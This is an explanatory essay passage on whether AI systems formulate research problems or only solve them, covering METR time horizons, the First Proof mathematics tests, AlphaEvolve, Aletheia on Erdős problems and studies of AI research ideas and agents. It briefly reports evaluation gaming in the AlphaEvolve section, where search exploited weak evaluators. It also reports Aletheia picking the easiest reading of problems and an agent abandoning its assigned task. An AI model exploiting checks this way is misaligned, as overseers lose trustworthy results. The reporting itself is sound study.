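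Help from experts does not always improve results much. *ScienceAgentBench* (2024), by Ziru Chen and colleagues, tested agents on 102 data-analysis tasks from 44 published papers, with and without knowledge that experts had written for each task. With three attempts per task, the best agent solved 32.4% without the experts' knowledge and 34.3% with it, a difference of two tasks. The advice sometimes pointed agents towards specialised tools that they used badly, when a simpler method might have worked. Cybench, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, has 40 tasks from computer security competitions and can guide a model through each one with a series of smaller questions. GPT-4o completed more tasks with this guidance, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed slightly fewer. There are several ways to break down a task, and the one a human chooses may not suit the model.

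### Scoring the formulation by itself

Another approach is to ask the model for a formulation and mark that. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does this with school arithmetic. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, and the model must find how much she earned. The usual test accepts only the answer, 10. The paper adds three tests. In the first, the model must give the expression 12 × (50/60) without evaluating it. In the second, letters replace the numbers, and the model must give x × (y/60). In the third, the model is given the expression and must find its value.

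They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are small by current standards, and at first did not let them write out intermediate steps. The models made fewer mistakes in writing the expression than in calculating its value. Letting them write out their steps (chain of thought) then raised accuracy by the following amounts, averaged over four models.

| What the model had to do | Gain from writing out steps |
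|---|---|
| Solve the whole problem | 62.8 points |
| Calculate a given expression | 58.7 points |
| Write the expression with numbers | 17.6 points |
| Write the expression with letters | 6.7 points |

Most of the gain from chain of thought was in calculation, though the first row alone might suggest that the models had learned to understand the problems. Cheng and colleagues also found signs inside the models that formulation and calculation are separate. In Llama 3 8B, the choice between adding and subtracting appeared around layers 13 and 14, and the calculation began around layer 18. When they copied the internal state for "x − y" into a run on a problem that called for 5 + 3, the model's calculation changed to 5 − 3.

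This does not show that formulation is the easy part, because a school word problem already states the question and every relevant quantity, and it has one right answer. The model only has to translate English into algebra, which is a small part of what a researcher does when formulating a problem. Even on this narrower task, Llama 3 8B got 45.7% of the expressions with letters right, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model got 76.8%.

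Optimization allows a richer version of the same test. A company describes a planning problem in prose, a language model turns it into variables, an objective and constraints, and a conventional solver finds the best plan. Because the solver is reliable, most failures come from the formulation. The NL4Opt competition (Ramamonjison et al., 2023) scored the formulation directly by comparing each entry's objective and constraints with a reference version. Other tests run the solver and check only the final value, which is simpler but can miss errors in the formulation.

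A bakery has 100 kg of flour. A loaf uses 1 kg and earns $2, and a cake uses 2 kg and earns $5. The bakery can sell at most 30 cakes and has promised a customer 20 loaves. The best plan is 30 cakes and 40 loaves, for $230. An AI model that left out the promise would get the same plan and pass, because the plan includes enough loaves anyway. If only 70 kg of flour arrives, the faulty formulation gives 30 cakes and 10 loaves for $170, which breaks the promise, while the correct one gives 25 cakes and 20 loaves for $165. A tester who checks only final answers therefore has to vary the numbers to catch the error. Comparing the formulation with a reference catches it immediately, but may reject a sound formulation that uses different variables.

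The prose in these tests contains all the necessary information, but real requests leave things out, and a competent formulator asks about them. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote vaguer versions of descriptions of real software faults. They compared agents given the full description, agents given only the vague one, and agents given the vague one that could also question a simulated user who knew the missing details. The models had trouble telling which descriptions were incomplete, but when they did interact with the user, their performance improved by up to 74% over working from the vague description alone.

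This comes closer to formulation as people practise it, since the agent has to notice that the task is not yet definite. The simulated user makes this easier than real work in one respect, because the missing details exist and the user will provide them. A client who has never thought about how warm the rooms should be can't do that, so the architect has to propose a temperature.

### Searches that people set up

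In some of the best-known mathematical work with AI, people write the test of success as a computer program. One example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. The operator supplies an evaluator, which scores each candidate, and a starting program with certain parts open to change. A language model proposes changes. The surrounding software runs each new program, scores the result, keeps the promising programs and includes some of them in later prompts. This cycle may repeat thousands of times.

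The operator makes several decisions before the search begins. Suppose the aim is to place 20 points in a square so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. The operator has chosen this problem and how to score an arrangement. They have also decided whether the model should write coordinates or a program that searches for them, and these choices lead to very different searches. The system contributes the search through programs, which may be far beyond what a person could do by hand.

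Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. They found that good expert advice in the prompt almost always led to much better results, and that AlphaEvolve developed the advice while keeping its main idea. They judged that the best results came from combining human expertise with the system's computing power. This finding rests on four mathematicians' experience over many problems rather than an ablation that measured the average gain, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. First Proof, a mathematics test, does the opposite and bars human help.

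They also found that the search exploited weak evaluators. If a function must be positive everywhere and the evaluator checks only a grid of points, a program can score well with a function that dips below zero between them. The operators then had to write a stricter test. Formulation therefore continued after the solving began, as the operators learned from the failed solutions what they had omitted. A published score from the final run doesn't reflect that work.

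### Time horizons and messy tasks

The evaluator METR uses a measure that seems at first to avoid the question of who supplied what. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. They used 170 tasks, from picking out a file in a few seconds to a day or more of programming or research engineering. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, estimated the time for others, and ran each model about eight times per task. Then they fitted the curve

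P(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β),

where t is the typical time of the people who succeeded, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and h and β are fitted to each model. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter, and the 50% horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

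People working for METR wrote each task's statement and scoring program before timing began. A horizon of eight hours therefore means eight hours of work on a task that someone has already specified. If a team spends two weeks deciding which experiment to run and a day running it, the measure includes only the day spent running it.

The measured length of a task also depends on how much the timed person knows beforehand. Kwa and colleagues tested models on changes to METR's own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A job that counts as ten hours when a contractor is timed might count as one hour when a maintainer is. What a maintainer already knows includes the formulation, such as which files matter and what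 the change is for.

The researchers scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether a task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they were improving at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. This is evidence against the idea that progress was confined to tidy problems, but it is limited. No task scored above 8 out of 16, while the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. All the tasks also had automatic scoring, so even the messiest came with a success test.

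Later analyses suggest treating the horizon lengths with some caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the rate of growth is better established than the length of any one horizon.

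That rate has since increased. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and recent models can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week. Does a longer horizon mean that people have less formulating to do? Not automatically. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as a series of E decisions and human effort as

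H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E.

Here ν is the share of decisions on which the system cannot guess what the person wants, and the other terms are the effort spent verifying, correcting and decomposing. In a simulation where ν was 0.3, a more capable system cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the size of the task still doubled the effort. Liang acknowledges assuming that result, and the simulation did not measure real people's work. Human effort could grow more slowly than the task if one broad instruction settles many later decisions, or if the system learns a person's wishes as it goes.

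METR's November 2026 update also added tasks that require judgement and have no automatic check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff marked them. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". So the models are improving at this too, but METR has too few such tasks to show how fast.

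Designing an evaluation requires full problem formulation, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and what will count as success. Someone scoring a philosophical argument is given a definite task, and the hard part is judging well. A task can also leave the formulation open but be easy to check, like finding a new algorithm that must pass an existing set of tests. The models' weaker results on "hard-to-score" work are therefore only partly evidence about formulation, and the evaluation-design task is the more relevant of the two.

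## Mathematics tests that bar human help

To measure problem solving alone, a tester can set the problem in advance and then forbid human help. This is hard to arrange in research mathematics because the answer to a solved problem is usually on the internet, where an AI system may find it, and an unsolved problem may be too hard for anyone to solve. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) avoided both difficulties in *First Proof* by using questions whose answers they had found but not yet published.

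The eleven mathematicians posted ten questions on 5 February 2026 and released the answers on 13 February. Each question had come up in one author's research and had a proof of about five pages or less. Most were lemmas (intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem), and Abouzaid and colleagues note that recognising them as crucial steps takes significant effort. The rules asked for a proof that an AI system had produced autonomously, with no human ideas and no human help to "isolate the core of the problem". They therefore excluded human help with formulation as well as with solving. But the participants ran their own systems, and nobody verified how they had obtained their proofs.

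### The first batch

OpenAI entered a model that it was still training, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After expert feedback, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed text between the model and ChatGPT for checking and style, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI judged that at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct.

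A person who suggests a strategy contributes to the plan of the proof, and one who asks for clarification may point the model to a weak point. Choosing among attempts contributes no mathematical idea, but it can raise the score a great deal. If a model finds a correct proof on 30% of independent attempts, an expert who can recognise a correct proof among four attempts raises the success rate to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

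Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a research agent that writes a proof and revises it until it passes the agent's own check or the agent runs out of attempts. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team pasted in the problems verbatim and ran the results through a prewritten checking and formatting prompt. They asked the system no follow-up questions, even about steps they did not understand, and published a card recording every human input. Aletheia solved six problems, according to a majority of the experts the team consulted, although two of the seven experts on Problem 8 disagreed. It returned no answer to the other four.

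Even this entry involved some human selection. The team ran two versions of Aletheia, one of which solved four problems and the other five, and used its own expertise to choose a preferred answer to each problem. The score of six therefore reflects both versions' answers and the team's choices between them.

The two companies scored five and six, but only three problems appear in both lists. OpenAI's model solved Problems 4 and 6, on which Aletheia returned nothing. It may have been better at those problems, or it may have solved them because of the suggestion to retry a promising strategy. OpenAI published examples meant to simulate its staff's prompts, which are less informative than a full transcript. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers found it hard in some cases to tell the AI's own work from that of mathematicians "guiding or coaxing it".

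A transcript would not settle every case either. Feng and colleagues imagine a reviewer who asks the system to explain a technical point and gets a more rigorous argument in reply. The question may contain no mathematics, but on problems this hard only an expert would know which step to ask about.

### Running the tests centrally

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves. They accepted only publicly available models and harnesses built on them. A harness is code that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and combines or checks its outputs. The organisers started a fresh cloud computer for each system, loaded a file containing the ten problems and collected the output within 24 hours (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system had one attempt, with no further interaction, but could fetch papers from the internet.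 The organisers then published the logs and the harnesses' code so that anyone could check for human hints.

Thirty experts graded the solutions under code names, with two or three referees for each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee was so sure another mathematician could fix it that they would not need to see the correction. The organisers describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed" in this batch and "not verified" in the first.

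Together, the four systems passed seven of the ten problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five for $117. Its prompt contained only the problem, a request for a complete and rigorous proof, and an instruction to work very hard. ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly on the same model, passed six for $3,186. Technical errors kept it from answering a problem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved, which may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven".

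ProofCouncil also passed two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed. Its developers decided how the system should divide its effort and check its work, but they contributed no ideas about any particular problem. So a ban on human help during the test doesn't exclude the general method that people wrote into the software.

The published literature is another source of help. Problem 2 was a variant of an old question about how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band. Richard Schwartz, who wrote the problem, had solved the original question, which had been open for almost 50 years. He expected that a good graduate student who knew that solution could settle the variant fairly quickly, while someone who did not might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. Some of the answers reused the labels in his paper without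 citing it. Human mathematicians also build on earlier papers, but much of the credit for these proofs belongs to Schwartz, who took no part in the run.

The third batch, in October 2026, kept the ban on human input but raised the length limit for the problems' human proofs from 8 pages to 12. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36, so the harness solved two more problems at an extra cost of about $926 each. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

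The organisers also changed the scoring. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), scores for correctness now ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. Negative scores discourage guessing, whereas wrong proofs had carried no penalty in the second batch. If a correct proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof would raise a system's expected score only if the proof was more likely than not to be correct. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, withheld answers to five problems and solved three of the other five, so its success rate was 30% of all ten problems, or 60% of those it answered.

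The two batches used different definitions of success and gave systems different reasons to submit, so it would be a mistake to add them together and report that ProofCouncil solved 15 of 20 problems. Ten problems are also too few to measure improvement precisely. Two systems with the same 60% chance of solving each problem would get scores that differ by two or more about half the time. There is plenty of other evidence that models improved between June and October, but a rise from five to seven does not show by how much.

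### What the problem statement supplies

The organisers acknowledge that their test leaves out the earlier stages of research. Abouzaid and colleagues call proof the "final and most well-specified stage" and give the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman proved it only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a process that describes how they change. In the June report, the organisers add that they have no "concrete proposals" for experiments on whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions and frameworks.

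Problem 7, in the second batch, shows how much of the work can lie in the definition. Sucharit Sarkar and two colleagues had invented a geometric object built from ways of joining the letters of a word with arcs. The problem defined this object, and the task was to determine whether it is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. Sarkar wrote that the novelty lay in the definition, and that the properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood it. He and his colleagues spent about an hour proving a weaker property and two or three more trying to extend the proof, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four AI systems also found counterexamples, but they started from the definition and question in the problem statement.

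The wording of a question can also give away part of the answer. Four of the ten problems in the second batch stated the result to prove, while others asked whether something was true. On two of the latter, a harness called Momus tried to prove the wrong answer, a mistake that stating the correct result would have prevented.

Problem 9 left more open by asking for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, which means a description of something that they count. Three systems passed with different descriptions, all correct, and the referees found each somewhat unnatural. Mathematicians prefer natural descriptions because they are easier to use in later work, but the quality of the description did not determine whether a solution passed.

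The organisers also screened the questions for whether a model could follow them. For the first batch, they tried roughly 20 and kept those that a model could restate in its own words from a statement of a page or less. This screening makes sense in a test of proof, because a failure might otherwise only mean that the model had misunderstood the question. But it removes questions whose formulation gives models trouble, so the scores are of little use for estimating how often that happens in ordinary research.

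Some questions were still ambiguous after the screening. In the first batch, one version of Aletheia took the term "slice filtration" in an archaic sense and answered a different question, and the experts agreed that the wording was ambiguous. Problem 7 of that batch relied on a convention that certain groups of symmetries are "linear", which a specialist would assume but which is not true of all such groups. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes how this convention could mislead an AI agent that was checking Aletheia's proofs. The researchers had to state the condition explicitly to test whether the agent could find the real error in one proof.

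### Correct proofs of unintended statements

Misreadings were far more common on problems nobody had screened. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of conjectures, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an earlier version of Aletheia on the 700 conjectures that the site then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

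| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |

Feng and colleagues first classed five of the 13 as new proofs, but *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to four after finding a published solution to one of them. The other nine problems already had published solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because it counts finding an old solution as a success and some of the 700 problems were not really open.

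The other 50 technically correct answers are more informative about formulation. Each was valid under some reading of the words, but not the one Erdős intended. The cause was most often a technical term with more than one accepted meaning. One such term was "convolution", which can refer to combining two functions through either sums or products. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but the team had not given them to Aletheia.

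Suppose a problem takes the function that is 1 on primes and 0 elsewhere, convolves it with itself, and asks whether the result is bounded. The answer depends on what "convolution" means. If it refers to products, the result at n is the number of ordered pairs of primes whose product is n. That is never more than two, because a number has only one prime factorisation, so the answer is yes. If it refers to sums, the result is the number of ordered pairs of primes whose sum is n. There are three such pairs for n = 10 and twelve for n = 100, and the number has no upper limit, so the answer is no. A solver who assumes the wrong meaning can therefore give a correct proof that doesn't answer the question asked.

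In other cases the written problem was wrong. Bloom's site had mistranscribed some statements, and Erdős had left conditions out of others. Aletheia gave a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75 as stated on the site. The site had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then explained that the paper's formulation was flawed and was not the problem Erdős meant.

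A reader who chooses between two meanings of a problem is doing part of the formulation, because the task isn't definite until that choice settles which objects the problem is about and what would count as an answer. Experts do this so quickly that they may not notice it. They know the conventions of the field, and they know that a conjecture Erdős thought worth recording probably doesn't have a two-line proof, so if they find one, they reread the question. Feng and colleagues report in their later paper that Aletheia, by contrast, often chose whichever reading was easiest to answer, even when a human expert would have seen that nobody could have meant it.

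Computer checking cannot catch this kind of error, because it only establishes that a proof fits the formal statement. Someone still has to decide whether that statement is the intended one. The slowest part of Feng and colleagues' project was checking whether each correct solution addressed the intended problem and whether it was already in the literature. People therefore did a good deal of formulation after the system had finished solving.

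The 50 misreadings do not cleanly measure Aletheia's ability to interpret problems, because the team had withheld the conventions and some of the statements were faulty. A second run that included the conventions would have shown how many misreadings were due to missing information. Later versions submitted twelve answers to First Proof and misread only one question, but they used stronger models, and the organisers had chosen questions that a model could follow.

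### One prompt for each problem

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given it. Mathematicians had already formulated these problems, and OpenAI chose which ones to try. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems it was given. Some of the results are of the highest importance, such as a proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions.

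These rates depend heavily on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a success rate of 45%. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit on spending, and resolved two. Four other models resolved none. The 9% in OpenAI's collection came from a different model and a different list, so the three figures are weak evidence of which system is best at solving problems.

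*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. They took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time on average, far less computing than OpenAI's disputed Navier–Stokes result, which used 10,000 agents. But one of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure.

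OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. The missing prompts matter most for the roughly 100 special cases, because readers can't tell for nearly all of them whether a person named the case in the prompt or the model chose it. If the model chose the case, it helped choose the question as well as prove the result.

One could argue that human formulation matters much less when one prompt is enough, because the person who types the prompt adds almost nothing. The argument is largely right about that person. When the prompt contains only the problem and a request for a proof, anyone could have typed it and got the same result. First Proof supports this with better records than OpenAI's collection, since GPT-6 Astra solved seven research problems with no coaching.

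The model may also do a lot of formulation while finding a proof. In the problem about equations and fractions, mathematicians had usually tried to describe the whole numbers within the fractions by a certain kind of formula, but nobody had succeeded. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof avoids that step and relies on two other new results from the same collection. This changed the representation and decomposition of the problem but not the question itself. A mathematician who suggested the new route would deserve much of the credit, so the model should get the same credit if the route was not in the prompt.

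But a short prompt can rely on a lot of earlier work. David Hilbert asked a version of this question for whole numbers in 1900, and proving that no algorithm answers it was impossible until logicians defined "algorithm" in the 1930s. A person can now type the question in one sentence because others spent decades making it precise. The model would have had nothing to prove without the people who formulated the problem, though anyone could have typed the prompt.

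The solved problems are also a selected group. One prompt was enough for them, but the model made no reported progress on about 3,600 others. Some of those may be too hard under any formulation, while others might become solvable with a better representation or a well-chosen lemma, much as expert advice helped AlphaEvolve. To find out, OpenAI could have experts reformulate a random sample of the unsolved problems, then run the model again on both the original and reformulated versions with the same computing budget.

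## Tests in which the AI system chooses the question or the plan

First Proof and OpenAI's collection both started from questions that mathematicians had already chosen. To test formulation, evaluators must leave part of that choice to the AI system and then judge how well it chose, which is harder than marking a proof. Two good researchers given the same topic may pick different questions that are both worth pursuing, so there is no answer key. A question's value can also take years to become clear. Nobody marking Simon's 1935 student project could have known that it would lead to decades of work.

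Judges therefore have to guess, and they may favour whatever sounds new. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked experts to score research proposals. Overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. The experts also disagreed a lot. When the researchers split them into two groups and checked whether both put the same ideas in the top or bottom quarter, the groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, agreement was 72% for papers submitted to a large AI conference, where reviewers can see results.

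The best AI judge that Si and colleagues tried did no better, agreeing with the experts 53% of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites later work in which AI-written reviews focused on technical validity and gave less attention to novelty than expert reviews did.

### Rating ideas before anyone tries them

The 2024 experiment compared ideas from people and from an AI system in natural-language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The researchers recruited 49 experts to write one idea each and 79 to review the ideas; 24 people did both. Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or bias, and had ten days to propose a new way of prompting a language model. The writers spent 5.5 hours on average and received $300, with a further $1,000 for the five best ideas.

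An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A third set contained AI ideas that Si picked by hand. All proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in one style so that reviewers could not recognise the source from the prose. These are the average scores out of 10.

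| | Human ideas | AI ideas ranked by AI | AI ideas picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

For the ideas that the AI ranked itself, only the advantage in novelty held up in all three of the researchers' statistical tests. The last column shows how much selection may matter. Si added nothing to the ideas, but 32 of the 49 he picked differed from the agent's own choices, and his set scored half a point higher overall than the agent's. A person can contribute to the formulation by recognizing which question is worth asking, even if someone else came up with it.

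The human ideas were probably not the experts' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average the writers placed their ideas around the top 43% of their past ideas. The experiment therefore compared fairly typical human ideas with AI ideas selected from thousands. Only about 200 of the 4,000 AI ideas on each topic were distinct, which would be a problem for a laboratory that wanted a varied research programme, though perhaps not for one that wanted a single good idea.

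### Carrying the ideas out

A high novelty rating doesn't show that an idea leads to good research, so Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*) had people carry out ideas from the first study. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI idea on a topic the participant had chosen, without saying which it was. The 43 people who finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas, spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

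This design isolates the idea by holding its execution constant. If AI systems had carried out the AI ideas and people had carried out their own, a poor result for the AI ideas might only have meant that the AI wrote bad code. Instead, similar researchers carried out both sets of ideas, and they could adjust experimental details but not the proposed method. They made about three changes per project in each group. Reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality.

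| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures, and all four differences were statistically significant. The human ideas then scored higher on every measure, but none of those differences was significant when each project was represented by one average score. Most become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but that test is weaker because several reviews describe the same project. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

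The experts overrated the AI ideas partly because, before execution, they often assumed that a method would work, whereas afterwards they could see whether it had. Some AI proposals also included work that was too expensive to carry out. One proposed a study with native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer had singled out as a possible major contribution, but the person who executed the project used an AI judge instead of the speakers. Six AI ideas and no human ideas had a human evaluation replaced in this way. Removing those six did not change the conclusions, so most of the drop in scores has another cause.

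Part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores after execution may come from how the agent selected them. Choosing the most impressive of 200 proposals tends to favor those that look better than they are, whereas the human writers submitted only one each. Scores before execution were in any case a poor guide to scores after it. AI ideas that seemed more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting afterward.

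The control over execution was good but not perfect. People given human ideas worked 113 hours on average, compared with 94 for those given AI ideas, which could have raised the scores of the human ideas. Another 23 people started but did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. One of them had an idea so vague that they would have had to invent the method themselves, and the researchers dropped that project. This avoided confounding the comparison, but it also left a failure of formulation out of the scores.

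This experiment measures what happens when an AI system formulates tasks for people to solve, the combination that seemed least worth trying in the earlier laboratory example about dividing credit. It covers only prompting methods that one person could test within three months, and the ideas came from a model released in 2024, so it provides little evidence about the quality of current models' ideas. It does show that an idea's rating on paper is weak evidence of its value, whichever model produced it.

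### Agents given an open question

In a more recent test, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the main research question from an unpublished paper and left almost everything after that to the agent. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent could not look up the answer. They then asked researchers who had written the paper, and had spent months on the same question, to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They call this method a "shadow evaluation" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

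The test used questions from two papers. One was whether the "personas" of language models, meaning stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing a model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the accuracy of TabPFN, a type of model for tabular data, falls on new data, before the right answers for that data are known. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had web access, six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and further credit for experiments.

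The instructions narrowed the problem considerably. The Personas question specified the general kind of method and three things the agent should produce, and the TabPFN question required a detector that exploited a property specific to such models. Both agents also knew the conference's review criteria. They still had to decide which hypotheses to test, which data and measures to use, what evidence would be enough, how to divide their time and when to abandon an approach.

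The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the Personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1. They considered the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents also did all the engineering without help, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their collaborators beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents instead had trouble deciding what to do next when their first hypotheses failed.

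Kirgis and colleagues sort the failures by cause, such as poor judgement or a lack of creativity, but admit that they disagree about the causes. Sorting the failures by stage is easier.

| What went wrong | Stage |
|---|---|
| The TabPFN agent stopped trying to build the required detector and argued that none could work | Framing |
| The Personas agent described behaviour with five hand-picked traits | Representation |
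| The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5 | Decomposition |
| The Personas agent measured traits mainly by counting words from a list for each trait | Choice of success test |
| Both papers were over the page limit and hard to read | Execution |

The word lists show how a bad success test can spoil otherwise competent work. If someone trains a model on cheerful text and then counts cheerful words, the score will rise whether or not the model's character has changed. In the TabPFN case, the agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tested do not work, but called it "a huge leap" to conclude that no signal could.

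A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, including the hand-picked traits. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not revisit the design. This suggests that an AI system can find a flaw in a formulation without being able to produce a better one. The evidence that it can find flaws is limited, though, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive.

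Kirgis and colleagues address the objection that six days is too short for work that took the original researchers months. They point out that both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent and that the reviewers complained about the choice of experiments, not their number. A second run on the TabPFN question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days and found a better dataset. This evidence about the agents is fairly convincing, but the study had no comparison group of people working under the same limits, so it does not measure how far the agents fell short of human researchers.

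The question given to the agent was also incomplete. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, added a side comment that it "basically misses the point of our paper", which was partly to create a space of traits that people could search when training future personas. The question did not mention this aim. As with Aletheia and the Erdős problems, the experts had not written down everything they wanted. Africa's formal objections do not depend on this comment, since a circular measure is bad whatever the aim, but the comment shows how hard it is to hand over a question without leaving out part of its formulation.

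The study covers two papers in one field, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation. Both models now have stronger successors.

### Systems that run the whole process

Some developers say their systems carry out research from beginning to end, but the significance of that claim depends on which step they count as the beginning. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that people usually choose the problem, representation, data and measure of success for a predictive system such as AlphaFold, which works out the shapes of proteins. Adam, a robot scientist that King's group built in the 2000s, did more. It formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments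 to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and used the results to revise its hypotheses, though its designers had built it for that one field.

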